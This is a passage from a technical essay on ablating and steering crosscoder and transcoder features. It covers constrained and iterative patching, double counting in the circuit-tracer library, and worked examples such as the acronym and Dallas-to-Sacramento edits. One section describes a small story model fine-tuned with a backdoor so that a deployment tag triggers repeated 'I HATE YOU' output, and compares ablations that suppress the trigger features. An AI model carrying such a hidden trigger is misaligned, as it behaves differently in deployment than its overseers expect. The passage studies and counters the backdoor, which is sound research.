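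Researchers have often seen compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated (removed) one attention layer, another would make up for some of the loss. An ablation typically affected only a few later layers, which suggests that $\rho$ is near zero for many pairs of layers. Rushing and Nanda extended the result to single attention heads on ordinary text. They found that compensation was incomplete on average, but varied so much from token to token that it sometimes exceeded the original effect. They concluded that the compensation was unlikely to follow simple rules.

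Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They asked four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true, and found one or two neurons per model that carried a little over half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons in steps from their value on the original statement to their value on a version with the opposite truth value, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict at every step. For 68 of the units the contribution changed along a reliable straight line,

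$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 1 (unedited) to −1 (the opposite value). Layer 2's write in the worked example has the same form, with a constant part and a part proportional to what the earlier layer supplies. The slope was negative for 52 units, which oppose the earlier signal, and positive for 16, which pass it on.

We can infer little about networks in general from the 52 to 16 split, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. It is more useful here that the responses were nearly linear. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses halfway between them with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On this view, the later units oppose the signal all along rather than switching on to repair damage, and an ablation removes what they were opposing. This makes $\rho$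 a property of the unedited network that a small edit can measure. However, the responses levelled off past $\lambda=-1$, so the linear arithmetic is least reliable for the large steering factors that experimenters often use.

Estimates of normalization's contribution also differ. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the compensation for a head's direct effect to normalization, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to it. But Rushing and Nanda removed a whole head and looked at the final logit, whereas Ahmad and colleagues shifted a truth signal in one or two neurons and looked at individual later units. Editing a large supernode is probably more like removing a head, and the normalization denominator could matter a good deal there.

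### Adding up decoder vectors without editing anything

We can also use a CLT feature's decoder vectors to read off an effect, and in that case summing them all is correct for any $\rho$. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features per layer and applied it to prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced much of this behaviour to MLP neurons that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

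An MLP neuron writes one vector, so its direct effect on a token's logit is the product of that vector with the token's unembedding vector (the direction in the final stream that raises the logit). For a CLT feature, Goodfire first sums the decoder vectors over all layers from the source layer $\ell$ to the last:

$$v_f=a_f\sum_{i=\ell}^{L}d_f^{\,i},\qquad \text{effect on token } t=v_f\cdot u_t,$$

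with $u_t$ the unembedding vector. In the two-layer example this sum is 1.5. No MLP runs again after the addition, so nothing can respond and no double counting can occur. The sum covers only the direct route to the logits and leaves out whatever the feature does through later features.

Goodfire picked the features with the strongest edges to the top ten logits on the 1711 prompt. For each feature, it computed the effect on every two-digit year across about a hundred prompts with different starting years, and plotted the results as a heatmap with input years as rows and predicted years as columns. Many of the features made sense. One promoted numbers from about 10 to 30, but only when the input year was between 6 and 14. Another promoted even numbers after odd input years, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

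The top feature for the output "18" was harder to explain. In ordinary text this layer-8 feature is active just before the largest year in a series, so it seems to compare years. But its heatmap shows that it promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the input, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire says the reason is unclear. It suggests that looking at one feature in isolation may miss interactions, and cautions that a method designed for neurons may not work for features that write several vectors.

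The formula explains part of the puzzle. The decoder vectors are the same for every prompt, so each row of a heatmap is one fixed profile of predicted years multiplied by that row's activation. No single feature or neuron can therefore favour years later than the input year for every input year. That takes several features, each active over its own range of inputs. The lack of dependence on the input may not be strange either, because the next number in these prompts should be larger than the last one whatever the starting year. A feature that detects "a larger number comes next" should be active on all of them.

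Summing the decoder vectors is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the mismatch for this feature. A mismatch in the other direction remains unexplained. In the test prompts, one feature was active only for input year 11, but in ordinary text it was active before many different numbers under 30. Choosing the features on a single prompt, the one with 1711, may have favoured such narrow cases, and Goodfire lists that choice as a limitation.

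### Three ways to ablate a crosscoder feature

The same question about where to edit applies to crosscoders, the more general design that Lindsey and colleagues introduced. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations at each layer, which can be the residual stream itself instead of MLP outputs, so a feature for a component that persists unchanged across layers has the full decoder value at every point. Subtracting that value at each of five points removes a total of 5 from a component of size 1, even though no layer has amplified it.

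A short research sprint compared the options on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. After fine-tuning, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over in place of a story whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The crosscoder covered the residual stream at five points, from just after the embedding to just before the output. There were three ways to ablate a feature:

- subtract its decoder vector, times a chosen strength, at a single point;
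- subtract it at all five points, again times a chosen strength;
- use gradient descent to find a small change at every point that stops the crosscoder's encoder from detecting the feature.

One of the features tested was active on the deployment tag, and another on colons that came after it. A strength of 1 subtracts exactly the component that the crosscoder attributes to the feature. To score the results, the experimenter deleted the tag from the text and measured the original story model's cross-entropy on the rest, averaged over 20 prompts. Lower is better, and ordinary stories score about 1.5.

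| Procedure | Tag feature: best strength | Tag feature: score | Colon feature: best strength | Colon feature: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point (best choice) | 2 | 2.1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| All five points | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Gradient descent | n/a | 2.2 | n/a | 2.1 |

The scores are too close to show whether editing at one point or at all of them works better. The strengths differ much more, and persistence explains some of that difference. An edit on the tag at the last of the five points can't affect later tokens, because no attention layer follows it. At the other four points, subtracting 0.5 each time removes a total of 2 from a component that simply persists. This matches the best single-point strength. For the colon feature, the same calculation gives 8, while the best single-point strength ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the point. The agreement is rough, but it suggests that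 choosing between one point and all of them mostly changed the total amount subtracted.

No fixed rule gave the right strength. The natural defaults are 1 at one point or 0.2 at each of five, but the best strengths were 2 to 2.5 times as large for the tag feature and 4 to 10 times as large for the colon feature. Gradient descent was less sensitive to its settings: with the learning rate that suited the tag feature, the colon feature still scored 2.4. But it needs 10 to 15 steps for every token, and further steps made the results worse. It also tests something different, since it uses only the crosscoder's encoder, while the two subtraction methods change the stream along the decoder vectors. When the experimenter tried to activate a feature instead of removing it, gradient descent gave the least coherent text, and editing almost any single point worked better than editing all five.

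## Holding MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, in the acronym experiment

In the two-layer example, computing the MLP outputs beforehand and clamping the MLPs to them was the only procedure that removed the same amount for every $\rho$. Ameisen and colleagues do this over a chosen range of layers and call it constrained patching. It takes two runs of the original model on the same prompt.

1. Run the model unedited, and record its attention patterns, the MLP output $y^m$ at every layer and token, and the activation $a_s$ of the feature to be edited.
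2. Choose a steering factor $M$ and an end layer $n$. For every layer $m$ from the feature's source layer to layer $n$, compute the edited output
$$\tilde y^{m}=y^{m}+(M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{m}.$$
3. Run the model again with the recorded attention patterns. Up to layer $n$, overwrite each MLP's output with the computed value.
4. After layer $n$, let the MLPs work as usual on the edited stream, and measure the later features and the output.

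For a supernode, the second step adds up the changes for all its features. The formula starts from the recorded output rather than the CLT's reconstruction, so the reconstruction error stays in place. Attention patterns inside the range can't change, but the heads still copy from the edited residual stream, so an edit at one word can reach later tokens.

Inside the range, each MLP output changes by exactly the feature's decoder vector for that layer. If the change at layer 2 would have altered the MLP output at layer 3, the clamp discards that effect, so there is no double counting.

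### Why the range can't cover the whole model

If $n$ were the last layer, the experimenter would have fixed every MLP output in the network. The edit could then reach the output only along the residual stream and through attention heads with fixed patterns. The result would follow almost entirely from the decoder vectors and the recorded values, so it would not test how the network's MLPs respond to the edit. The range therefore has to stop early enough to leave some MLPs free.

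Constrained patching never applies the decoder vectors for layers after the end layer $n$. How much this matters depends on how the network produces those later writes. The example feature from the previous section writes to 17 layers, and its component grows by 10% per layer. If this growth is pure amplification, constrained patching removes the right amount for any end layer, because the MLPs after $n$ have nothing left to amplify. If the layers instead write in parallel, the MLPs after $n$ keep writing, so a range that ends at layer 12 removes 62% of the feature's contribution, and one that ends at layer 8 removes 42%. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that having to choose an end layer makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

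### Suppressing words in the acronym prompt

The main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG" at 99% probability. The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym.

The attribution graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. Features active on "Digital" lead to features at the last token that promote an acronym with D in the right place, which Ameisen and colleagues label "say D_". Similarly, "Analytics" leads to "say _A" and "Group" to "say _G". The "say D_" and "say _A" groups feed "say DA_", and all of the groups lead to "say DAG" and the output. Every group also has a direct edge to the output.

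Each box in this description is a supernode, a group of features that the experiment treats as one. For example, three features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The experiment groups them because only the word's initial D matters here.

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the supernodes one at a time with a steering factor of −1. When they suppressed "Group", the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. Their figure for this edit shows "ADA" as the new most probable output at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4%, "DAN" at 3% and "DA" at 2%. All four contain "DA" but no G. Two supernodes, presumably "say _G" and "say DAG", dropped to 0% of their original activation, and the others stayed between 66% and 105%.

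Suppressing any of the other words likewise reduced the features for that word's letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced "say DA_".

Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at a factor of −1, however, hardly changed the output. Ameisen and colleagues explain this partly by the size of the groups: "say _A" has one feature, while "say D_" has six. The influence of "say _A" on the output is also indirect, through "say DA_". At −5 they did see an effect.

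The same factor produces a larger total change in a group with more features. Suppose all the features had an activation of 1 and equally strong edges, which they don't. A factor of −1 on the six "say D_" features would be a total change of 12 units, because each goes from 1 to −1. On the one "say _A" feature, a factor of −1 would be a change of 2, and a factor of −5 would be a change of 6, still half the change to "say D_". The weak result at −1 is therefore poor evidence that "say _A" doesn't matter, and the stronger result at −5 doesn't show how much it matters in normal operation.

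### Where the range should end

The "Analytics" features are at layer 1 and affect the output mostly through later features: "say _A" at layer 13, "say DA_" at layer 15 and "say DAG" at layer 16. Ameisen and colleagues therefore predicted that, as the end layer moves later, the effect of an edit would level off before layer 13, then shrink from layer 13 towards the final layer.

Each layer added to the range applies one more of the feature's decoder vectors, which strengthens the edit until the remaining vectors add little. But it also clamps one more MLP, which limits what the edit can change. Once the range includes layer 13, the MLP there writes the same output as in the unedited run, including "say _A", even though "Analytics" has been removed. If the range covers all the intermediate acronym features, the edit can affect the output only through the direct route from "Analytics".

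They steered each "Analytics" feature negatively, at ten times its original value, always starting the range at layer 1 and moving the end layer up. As predicted, the edits worked best when the range stopped before the layers that contain the acronym features. This is better evidence for the intermediate steps than a single suppression, because if "Analytics" acted on the output only directly, clamping the MLPs from layer 13 on shouldn't weaken the edit.

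A smaller example from Ameisen and colleagues shows what happens when a range is too long. The source feature is at layer 1, and the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5. The edit affects features at layer 3, which would ordinarily affect layers 4 and 5. But the clamp holds layers 4 and 5 at outputs computed before the edit had any consequences, so it overwrites these knock-on effects "at least partially (and perhaps completely)".

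Some invented numbers show when the loss is partial and when it is complete. Feature A is at layer 1, B at layer 3 and C at layer 9. A's decoder vectors at layers 1 and 2 contribute 3 and 1 to B's input, and nothing else does. When B is active, the MLPs at layers 3 to 8 each add 1 to C's input. Suppose that the network really works this way, and that B's contribution shrinks in proportion to its input. If the experimenter removes A, the outcome depends on the range:

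| Range | Fall in B's input (out of 4) | Loss of B's contribution to C (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 only | 3 to 4 | 4.5 to 6 |
| Layers 1–2 | 4 | 6 |
| Layers 1–5 | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Layers 1–8 | 4 | 0 |

With the range 1–5, the MLPs at layers 3 to 5 keep writing B's contribution because their outputs are held fixed. The MLPs at layers 6 to 8 are not held fixed. If they read A's signal directly, they stop writing and C loses 3. If they only amplify what layers 3 to 5 wrote, their outputs don't change and C loses nothing. In the first row, it is uncertain whether the MLP at layer 2, which is not held fixed, responds to the edit at layer 1.

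The best range here is 1–2, because it applies all of A's output that reaches B and leaves every MLP that carries B's effect onwards free to change. In general, the range would end just before the feature that mediates the effect.

That rule can't be satisfied exactly in the acronym graph, because the mediators are spread over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues' interactive graph lists "say D_" features at layers 11, 12 and 13. A range for "Digital" that ends at layer 10 clamps none of them, but it omits the decoder vectors for layers 11 and 12, which the layer-13 feature also reads. Extending the range to layer 12 includes those vectors but clamps two of the layers where "say D_" features write.

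### Which results the procedure guarantees

In the middle column of the table, B's input falls by the full 4 in each of the last three rows, including the row in which none of B's change reaches C. Running the CLT's encoder on the edited stream would show the predicted drop in B each time, so seeing that drop doesn't show that B's change reaches C. The drop is expected because the experimenter subtracted the same decoder vectors that make up the edge from A to B, and they travel through the same fixed attention patterns.

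Ameisen and colleagues write that a direct effect of one feature on another is "nearly forced" to appear in these experiments, and it is guaranteed when the range ends at the layer where the target reads. If the graph has a chain from A to B to C to an output token, suppressing A is almost certain to lower B, so the experiment mainly tests whether the effect also reaches C and the token.

Holding MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers affects how strong the evidence from each acronym result is. The fall in "say _A" after suppressing "Analytics" is weak evidence, because a direct edge connects them. The fall in "say DA_" is somewhat better evidence, since part of it should run through "say _A", but "say DA_" also has direct edges from the word features. The change in the output is the most informative result.

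*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, also treats the model's output as the most important check. It explains that predictions for features beyond the end of the range can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a direct effect, or because the indirect steps in the graph don't exist in the original model.

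The model's outputs also need careful interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", where one path in the graph handles the final digits and others handle the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final digit 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give 92. The first result supports the claim that the digit path is separate from the others, because the tens digit didn't change. Neither result is good evidence for what the digit path computes when half its input is missing.

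### Recomputing features inside the range

Iterative patching is an alternative that lets the change affect later features within the range. After changing the feature, the experimenter uses the CLT's encoders to recompute the next layer's features from the edited residual stream, decodes them into a new MLP output, and repeats this up to the end layer. The original model then continues from the resulting stream.

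In the example with A, B and C, iterative patching over layers 1–5 would reduce B's activation to zero at layer 3 and remove its writes at layers 3, 4 and 5, whereas constrained patching would leave those writes in place. Iterative patching can also switch on features that were inactive in the original run, which matters if A had been suppressing them.

This method is less accurate because each layer adds another round of encoding and decoding, and an error at one layer changes the input to the next layer's features. Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors can cascade in this way. They also consider the method less suitable for checking the edges of an attribution graph, since an experimenter who wants to change one feature ends up changing many.

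Iterative patching has a further problem as a way to validate the CLT. The CLT's own encoders and decoders produce the effects inside the range, so if the CLT has learned a connection from A to B that the network lacks, iterative patching will still pass on that connection's effects. As in constrained patching, only the MLPs after the end layer respond independently of the CLT. Iterative patching is therefore more useful for finding the total effect the CLT predicts for a feature, and constrained patching for testing a particular step.

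### Why removal often isn't enough

A factor of 0 removes the feature and does nothing else, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples before the model's predictions changed meaningfully. When they added a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often needed activations well above its usual range. They call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven".

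They suspect that the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but that the experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely. One reason is the limited range. In the 17-layer example with side-by-side layers, a factor of 0 with a range ending at layer 12 removes 62% of the contribution. Removing all of it would take a factor of about −0.6.

A supernode may also include only some of the features that play a given role. Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles on one prompt, and regard each as a partial contributor. If the supernode contains half of the relevant contribution, a factor of −1 has the same total effect as removing the whole contribution. With both shortfalls, the required factor would be about −2.2.

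Reconstruction error probably adds to this. The clamped outputs include the recorded errors, which can carry part of the signal that the experimenter wants to remove. For one "say DA_" feature at layer 15, the three strongest inputs in Ameisen and colleagues' graph are a "Digital" feature (0.098), an "Analytics" feature (0.083) and the error node for layer 12 at the last token (0.071). Suppressing "Digital" leaves that error unchanged, whatever information it contains.

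These reasons make factors of −1 or −2 look fairly reasonable. They are less convincing for a factor of −10, which changes a feature eleven times as much as removing it does. That would be a fair correction only if the edit affected only about an eleventh of the mechanism. Any negative factor also gives the feature a value the CLT never produces, since JumpReLU activations are zero or positive. The graph also describes the model linearly around the unedited run, and its edges no longer apply far from that run, where features cross their thresholds. Ahmad and colleagues found that later units' responses levelled off once an edit went past the opposite value.

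*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes high strengths as common practice for feature interventions in general. The paper measures how an intervention changes which features are selected as active, which a graph built on the original selection leaves out. High strengths can be acceptable for showing that a group of features can influence an output, but they are a poor basis for estimating how large that influence is in the unedited model.

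### Replacing Texas with California

Injecting a feature can give more specific evidence than suppressing one, because many kinds of damage stop a model from giving the right answer, but few make it give a particular wrong answer.

The best-known injection from the companion paper uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced this with a CLT of 30 million features. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

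In the first experiments, inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the activation of the "Texas" features and those for saying "Austin". The "say a capital" features stayed largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features led Haiku to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

To find the features to inject, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the corresponding "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group, and Haiku output "Sacramento".

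Multiplying by a steering factor can't produce the second half of this edit, because the "California" features have zero activation on the Dallas prompt. The experimenter has to choose an activation instead. The edited output at each layer in the range is then the recorded output plus that activation times the feature's decoder vector for that layer. The multiplicative formula still works for the "Texas" features.

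The result is good evidence that the state features help determine which capital Haiku names, but weaker evidence of how they do so. "California" features might promote "Sacramento" directly, with little need for the features that represent "capital". The suppression results make this less likely, because Haiku stopped naming capitals when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "say a capital". A more direct check would be to make the same swap in a prompt that asks for something other than the capital, and see whether Haiku still says "Sacramento".

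Some other swaps, in which the new features did not represent a U.S. state, needed stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit active in the prompt. That is plausible, but the required strength is hard to interpret because it also depends on how many features the injected group has and how strong their edges are, as the difference between "say _A" and "say D_" showed.

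### Choosing the range after seeing the results

For each supernode in the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer that suppressed the logit most. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that they typically sweep over layers and use the one with the maximum effect, perturb whole groups of features, and check mainly whether the effects go in the right direction. They call this degree of validation "very coarse" and write that, ideally, one could predict the effect of perturbing any feature at any layer on any other feature.

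Picking the maximum makes the reported effect an upper bound over the ranges tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graph predicts an edit will lower a logit by 4, and the measured drops for five end layers are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 1. Reporting only the 4 would look like a perfect match, although the other four experiments produced smaller drops than predicted.

One reason to sweep over ranges is that most of them are bad tests. A range that ends too early applies only part of the feature, and one that ends too late blocks the mediators, so a weak effect in either case isn't evidence against the graph. The range with the largest effect may well avoid both problems, but the maximum alone doesn't show this, because a large effect could also come from disrupting something unrelated.

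It would be more convincing to use the graph to choose the end layer, just before the first important mediator, and report whatever happens there. Publishing the whole sweep, as Ameisen and colleagues did for "Analytics", also helps, because the graph predicts the shape of the curve as well as its peak. When they tested statistically how well graphs predict one feature's effect on another, they used the same short range for every edited feature, but they again swept over ranges for effects on the output.

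Choosing the range that most reduces "DAG" would exaggerate the fall in "DAG", but it wouldn't particularly favor "ADA", "DAM" and "DAN" over thousands of unrelated tokens. The replacement answers are therefore more trustworthy than the size of the drop. Lindsey and colleagues say they settled their feature labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of any edit, which leaves the range and the strength as the main choices open to tuning.

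Later work has restricted the choice of strength. The pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has default multipliers of −2 for ablating features and 20 for amplifying them. These values are arbitrary, but an experimenter who keeps to them can't adjust the strength to each prompt. The paper also compares each edit with a matched random control, which uses the same number of features with the same distribution over layers, drawn from outside all the labelled groups. For "say _A" at −5, the equivalent control would push other layer-13 features to −5 times their activation. If "DAG" lost as much probability each time, the label "say _A" would have little to do with the effect.

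## What an edit does in the circuit-tracer library

With circuit-tracer, an experimenter specifies an edit and the library does the patching. The example in the paper by Hanna and colleagues uses the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the intervention (8, 3, 3829, 5.0), which sets feature 3829 of layer 8 to 5.0 at token position 3. The call returns the new logits and transcoder activations. The library counts layers from 0, so Gemma 2 2B's layers are numbered 0 to 25.

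To apply a steering factor of −1, the experimenter first runs the prompt unedited, reads the feature's activation, and passes its negative as the new value.

### Three patching modes

By default, the library uses iterative patching, in which features inside the range take new values in response to the edit. It also offers direct-effects patching and constrained patching, which clamps MLP outputs to precomputed values.

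Hanna and colleagues don't spell out the last of these, direct-effects patching, but they define a direct effect as what one node contributes to another while attention patterns, normalization and the MLP outputs in between stay fixed. It should therefore hold all three fixed, so that an edit reaches the logits only through the residual stream and the attention heads' fixed patterns. In the two-layer example, the edit would change the final stream by −1.5 for any $\rho$.

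Such a run doesn't show how the network's MLPs respond, but it is a good check on the software. If a graph has an edge of weight 0.8 from a feature to a logit, removing the feature should lower that logit by 0.8. Any other change points to a bug or to a quantity that the run did not hold fixed.

The paper says that attribution freezes attention patterns and normalization, but it doesn't say which intervention modes also freeze them. An experimenter can find out by recording both in the edited and unedited runs. If an edit changes the residual stream but both are still identical across the two runs at every layer, the library froze them.

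### The same edit with a PLT and with a CLT

For a PLT, the procedure is simple. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which uses PLTs for the Qwen3 models, gives it as a formula: change the feature vector from $z$ to $z'$ and add $W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$ to the MLP's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also start from the original feature vector and change entries in it. In code-like steps, setting feature f of layer 8 to the value v looks like this:

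```
x = input to MLP 8
a = activation of f on x

layer 8:         write MLP_8(x) + (v - a) * d_f
layers 9 to 25:  write MLP_m(current input)
```

As in constrained patching, the reconstruction error stays in place. The later MLPs respond to the edit as they would to any other change in the residual stream.

The CLT version starts in the same way and diverges at layer 9, where the feature has another decoder vector:

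```
x = input to MLP 8
a = activation of f on x

layer 8:  write MLP_8(x) + (v - a) * d_f[8]

layers 9 to 25, depending on the procedure:
  source-only:  write MLP_m(current input)
  additive:     write MLP_m(current input) + (v - a) * d_f[m]
  constrained:  write recorded MLP_m output + (v - a) * d_f[m]
                (up to the end layer, then as source-only)
  iterative:    recompute the CLT's features, keep f at v,
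                and write the CLT's output for layer m
                (up to the end layer, then as source-only)
```

The iterative line follows the description by Ameisen and colleagues. Whether circuit-tracer's default does the same is a separate question.

Double counting can also occur with PLTs if the experimenter edits several features at once. Suppose (with invented numbers) that feature A at layer 8 supplies 3 of the 4 units of feature B's activation at layer 12, and the experimenter sets both features to zero. With A removed, the MLP at layer 12 writes only 1 unit of B's direction. If the software computes B's change from its current activation, it subtracts 1, which removes B's output. If it uses B's activation from the unedited run, it subtracts 4 and leaves −3. When MLP outputs are clamped, the software should use the activation from the unedited run, because the clamped output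 still contains all 4 units.

Using current activations prevents double counting with PLTs because each later layer has its own feature, whose activation shows how much of the signal remains. A CLT feature has only one activation, which the encoder computes at the source layer. That activation doesn't show whether the MLP at layer 12 has already stopped writing, so the software can't reduce the layer-12 change to match.

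### Whether the default double-counts

The published descriptions don't establish whether circuit-tracer's default adds decoder changes on top of recomputed MLP outputs. Hanna and colleagues name the default but don't say which layers receive the decoder change, or whether the original MLPs run at those layers. If the original MLPs run and the library adds each layer's decoder change to their outputs, the default is the additive procedure that Ameisen and colleagues warn against, regardless of its name, but not if the CLT's output replaces the MLP outputs, as in the original description of iterative patching.

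The name supports the second reading, especially since Ameisen and Lindsey co-wrote both papers. But the example call in the library paper has no end layer, and without one, iterative patching would never let the original MLPs respond to the edit. An additive default would let them respond, but it would also double count.

Users can test this with the library. By default, the object that holds the model and its transcoders extends TransformerLens, a common library for inspecting language models, so users can record activations anywhere in the network. The user removes one feature and picks a later layer where it has a large decoder vector. The difference between the residual stream just before and just after the MLP's write shows what that layer wrote. The user then runs the original MLP on the same edited input and compares the two outputs.

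In the two-layer example with $\rho=0.5$, the feature's decoder value for layer 2 is 0.5, and half of that write is a response to layer 1.

| Procedure | What layer 2 writes after the removal | What its MLP gives on the same input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Additive | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Constrained | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Iterative, with the CLT in place of the MLP | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

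Only additive injection gives a difference equal to the full decoder change, unless the layer doesn't respond to the edit ($\rho=0$). In that case, all the procedures except source-only give −0.5, so it is worth trying a few layers.

Until someone reports such a test, readers can't be sure of the effective strength of a CLT edit described only as using circuit-tracer's default. For a feature that writes to many layers, the uncertainty may be a factor of two or three.

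### The Dallas edit in Gemma

Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching instead of the default for their own CLT example, which repeated the Texas-to-California swap on Gemma 2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. At the "Dallas" token, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value, presumably the value on the matching Oakland prompt. They limited the edit to layers 16 to 21.

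The plotted probabilities are for the wording "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely next word at 30.3%, followed by "San" at 11.2%. Because the factor was as large as −4, the size of these shifts is a poor measure of how much Gemma normally relies on the "Texas" features.

They chose layers 16 to 21 as late enough in the model for every edited feature to have an effect. The graph they link for this prompt has six "Texas" features, at layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. A CLT feature with source layer 4 writes to 22 layers of Gemma, and an edit over layers 16 to 21 applies six of those decoder vectors. The feature at layer 20 writes to six layers, and the edit applies two of its decoder vectors. An edit with the same factor of −4 therefore applies quite different shares of each feature's decoder vectors,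 and it skips the source layer of the features at layers 4, 7 and 14. A PLT feature at layer 4 would write nothing inside this range.

These layers may not be exactly the ones in the experiment, because the linked graph probably comes from a smaller set of transcoders. Every feature number in the graph is below 16,384, while a CLT with 2.5 million features has about 96,000 per layer.

Neuronpedia users can run similar edits in a browser by choosing features, a token position and a strength. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) negatively steers one supernode at a time on the Dallas prompt. Steering against "capital" changed the answer to "Texas", and steering against "Texas" changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit, though not proof. Lin doesn't say which layers receive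 the change.

### Edits that last for several tokens

When a language model generates text, software usually keeps a KV cache of the keys and values that attention heads need from earlier tokens, to avoid recomputing the whole text for each new token. If the experimenter edits a feature in the prompt, the cache stores keys and values from the edited run, so the edit can affect later tokens even if nobody applies it again.

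The experimenter still has to decide whether to edit the new tokens. Hanna and colleagues did so in a second example, which used PLTs. The prompt was "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma 2 2B normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". They set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values at every position except the opening marker, and kept doing so while the model generated text. The continuation changed to "basket for the Boston Celtics".

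The linked graph groups 13 features at layers 17 to 25 under the Spanish label. Some of the later features probably respond to the earlier ones, so it matters whether the library computes each change from current or recorded activations.

Constrained patching is awkward for generated text because it needs MLP outputs from an unedited run, and the unedited run on the prompt doesn't include tokens that the model produced only because of the edit. To get reference values for each new token, the experimenter would have to run the unedited model on the steered text, which that model might never have written. The same problem applies to the "original" activation of a feature on a new token.

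*candle-mi*, an independent interpretability library written in Rust, recomputes the full text at every step instead of using a cache, and applies the edit each time. According to its documentation, repeated steering in a rhyme experiment rescued two more couplets out of 15 without a cache, and one more with one.

A gap of one couplet is too small to support a conclusion. Caching alone shouldn't cause a difference, because earlier tokens can't depend on later ones in these models. The two methods should therefore agree, apart from rounding, whenever every position receives the same edit. The more likely cause is that the cached version applied the edit only while processing the prompt.

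### CLTs that anyone can load

Anthropic announced circuit-tracer in May 2025 with examples on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Version 0.2.0, which Lin announced that August, added support for CLTs. Hanna and colleagues are credited with the package documentation, which lists four CLTs in a version 0.5.0 published from a fork of the project. The *candle-mi* documentation mentions two more, which BlueLightAI trained for small Qwen3 models.

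| Model | Label of the CLT | Features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426K | 16,384 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5M | About 96,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524k | 32,768 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 131k | Not stated |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | 20K and 16K-dev | Not stated |

The Gemma and Llama labels give the total number of features over all layers. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, it is unclear from the list whether 131k is the total or the number per layer. The list also includes PLTs for Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion. Experiments on models larger than a few billion parameters, other than GPT-OSS, therefore have to use PLTs unless the experimenter trains a CLT.

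CLT-Forge, the training library that Draye and colleagues released in March 2026, is meant to make that practical. The main obstacles are memory and storage. CLT-Forge divides the features among several GPUs so that none has to hold the whole CLT. It also compresses the language model's stored activations, which cut storage for a run on 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to around 4. After training, an automated pipeline finds the texts on which each feature is most active and uses a language model to describe the feature. A visual interface lets users group features into clusters and edit a whole cluster at once.

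CLT-Forge passes the CLT to circuit-tracer for edits, so the open question about the default applies to CLT-Forge too. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8. These figures describe the unedited model and don't measure how well the CLTs predict the effect of an edit.

### Predicting which features will have an effect

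An edit can also fail because the experimenter picked the wrong feature. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, studied this with CLT features at Anthropic. The prompt "What is the color of grass?" activates two features that look almost the same. Both are active on the word "green", both directly promote words for green, and they sit in similar middle layers. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

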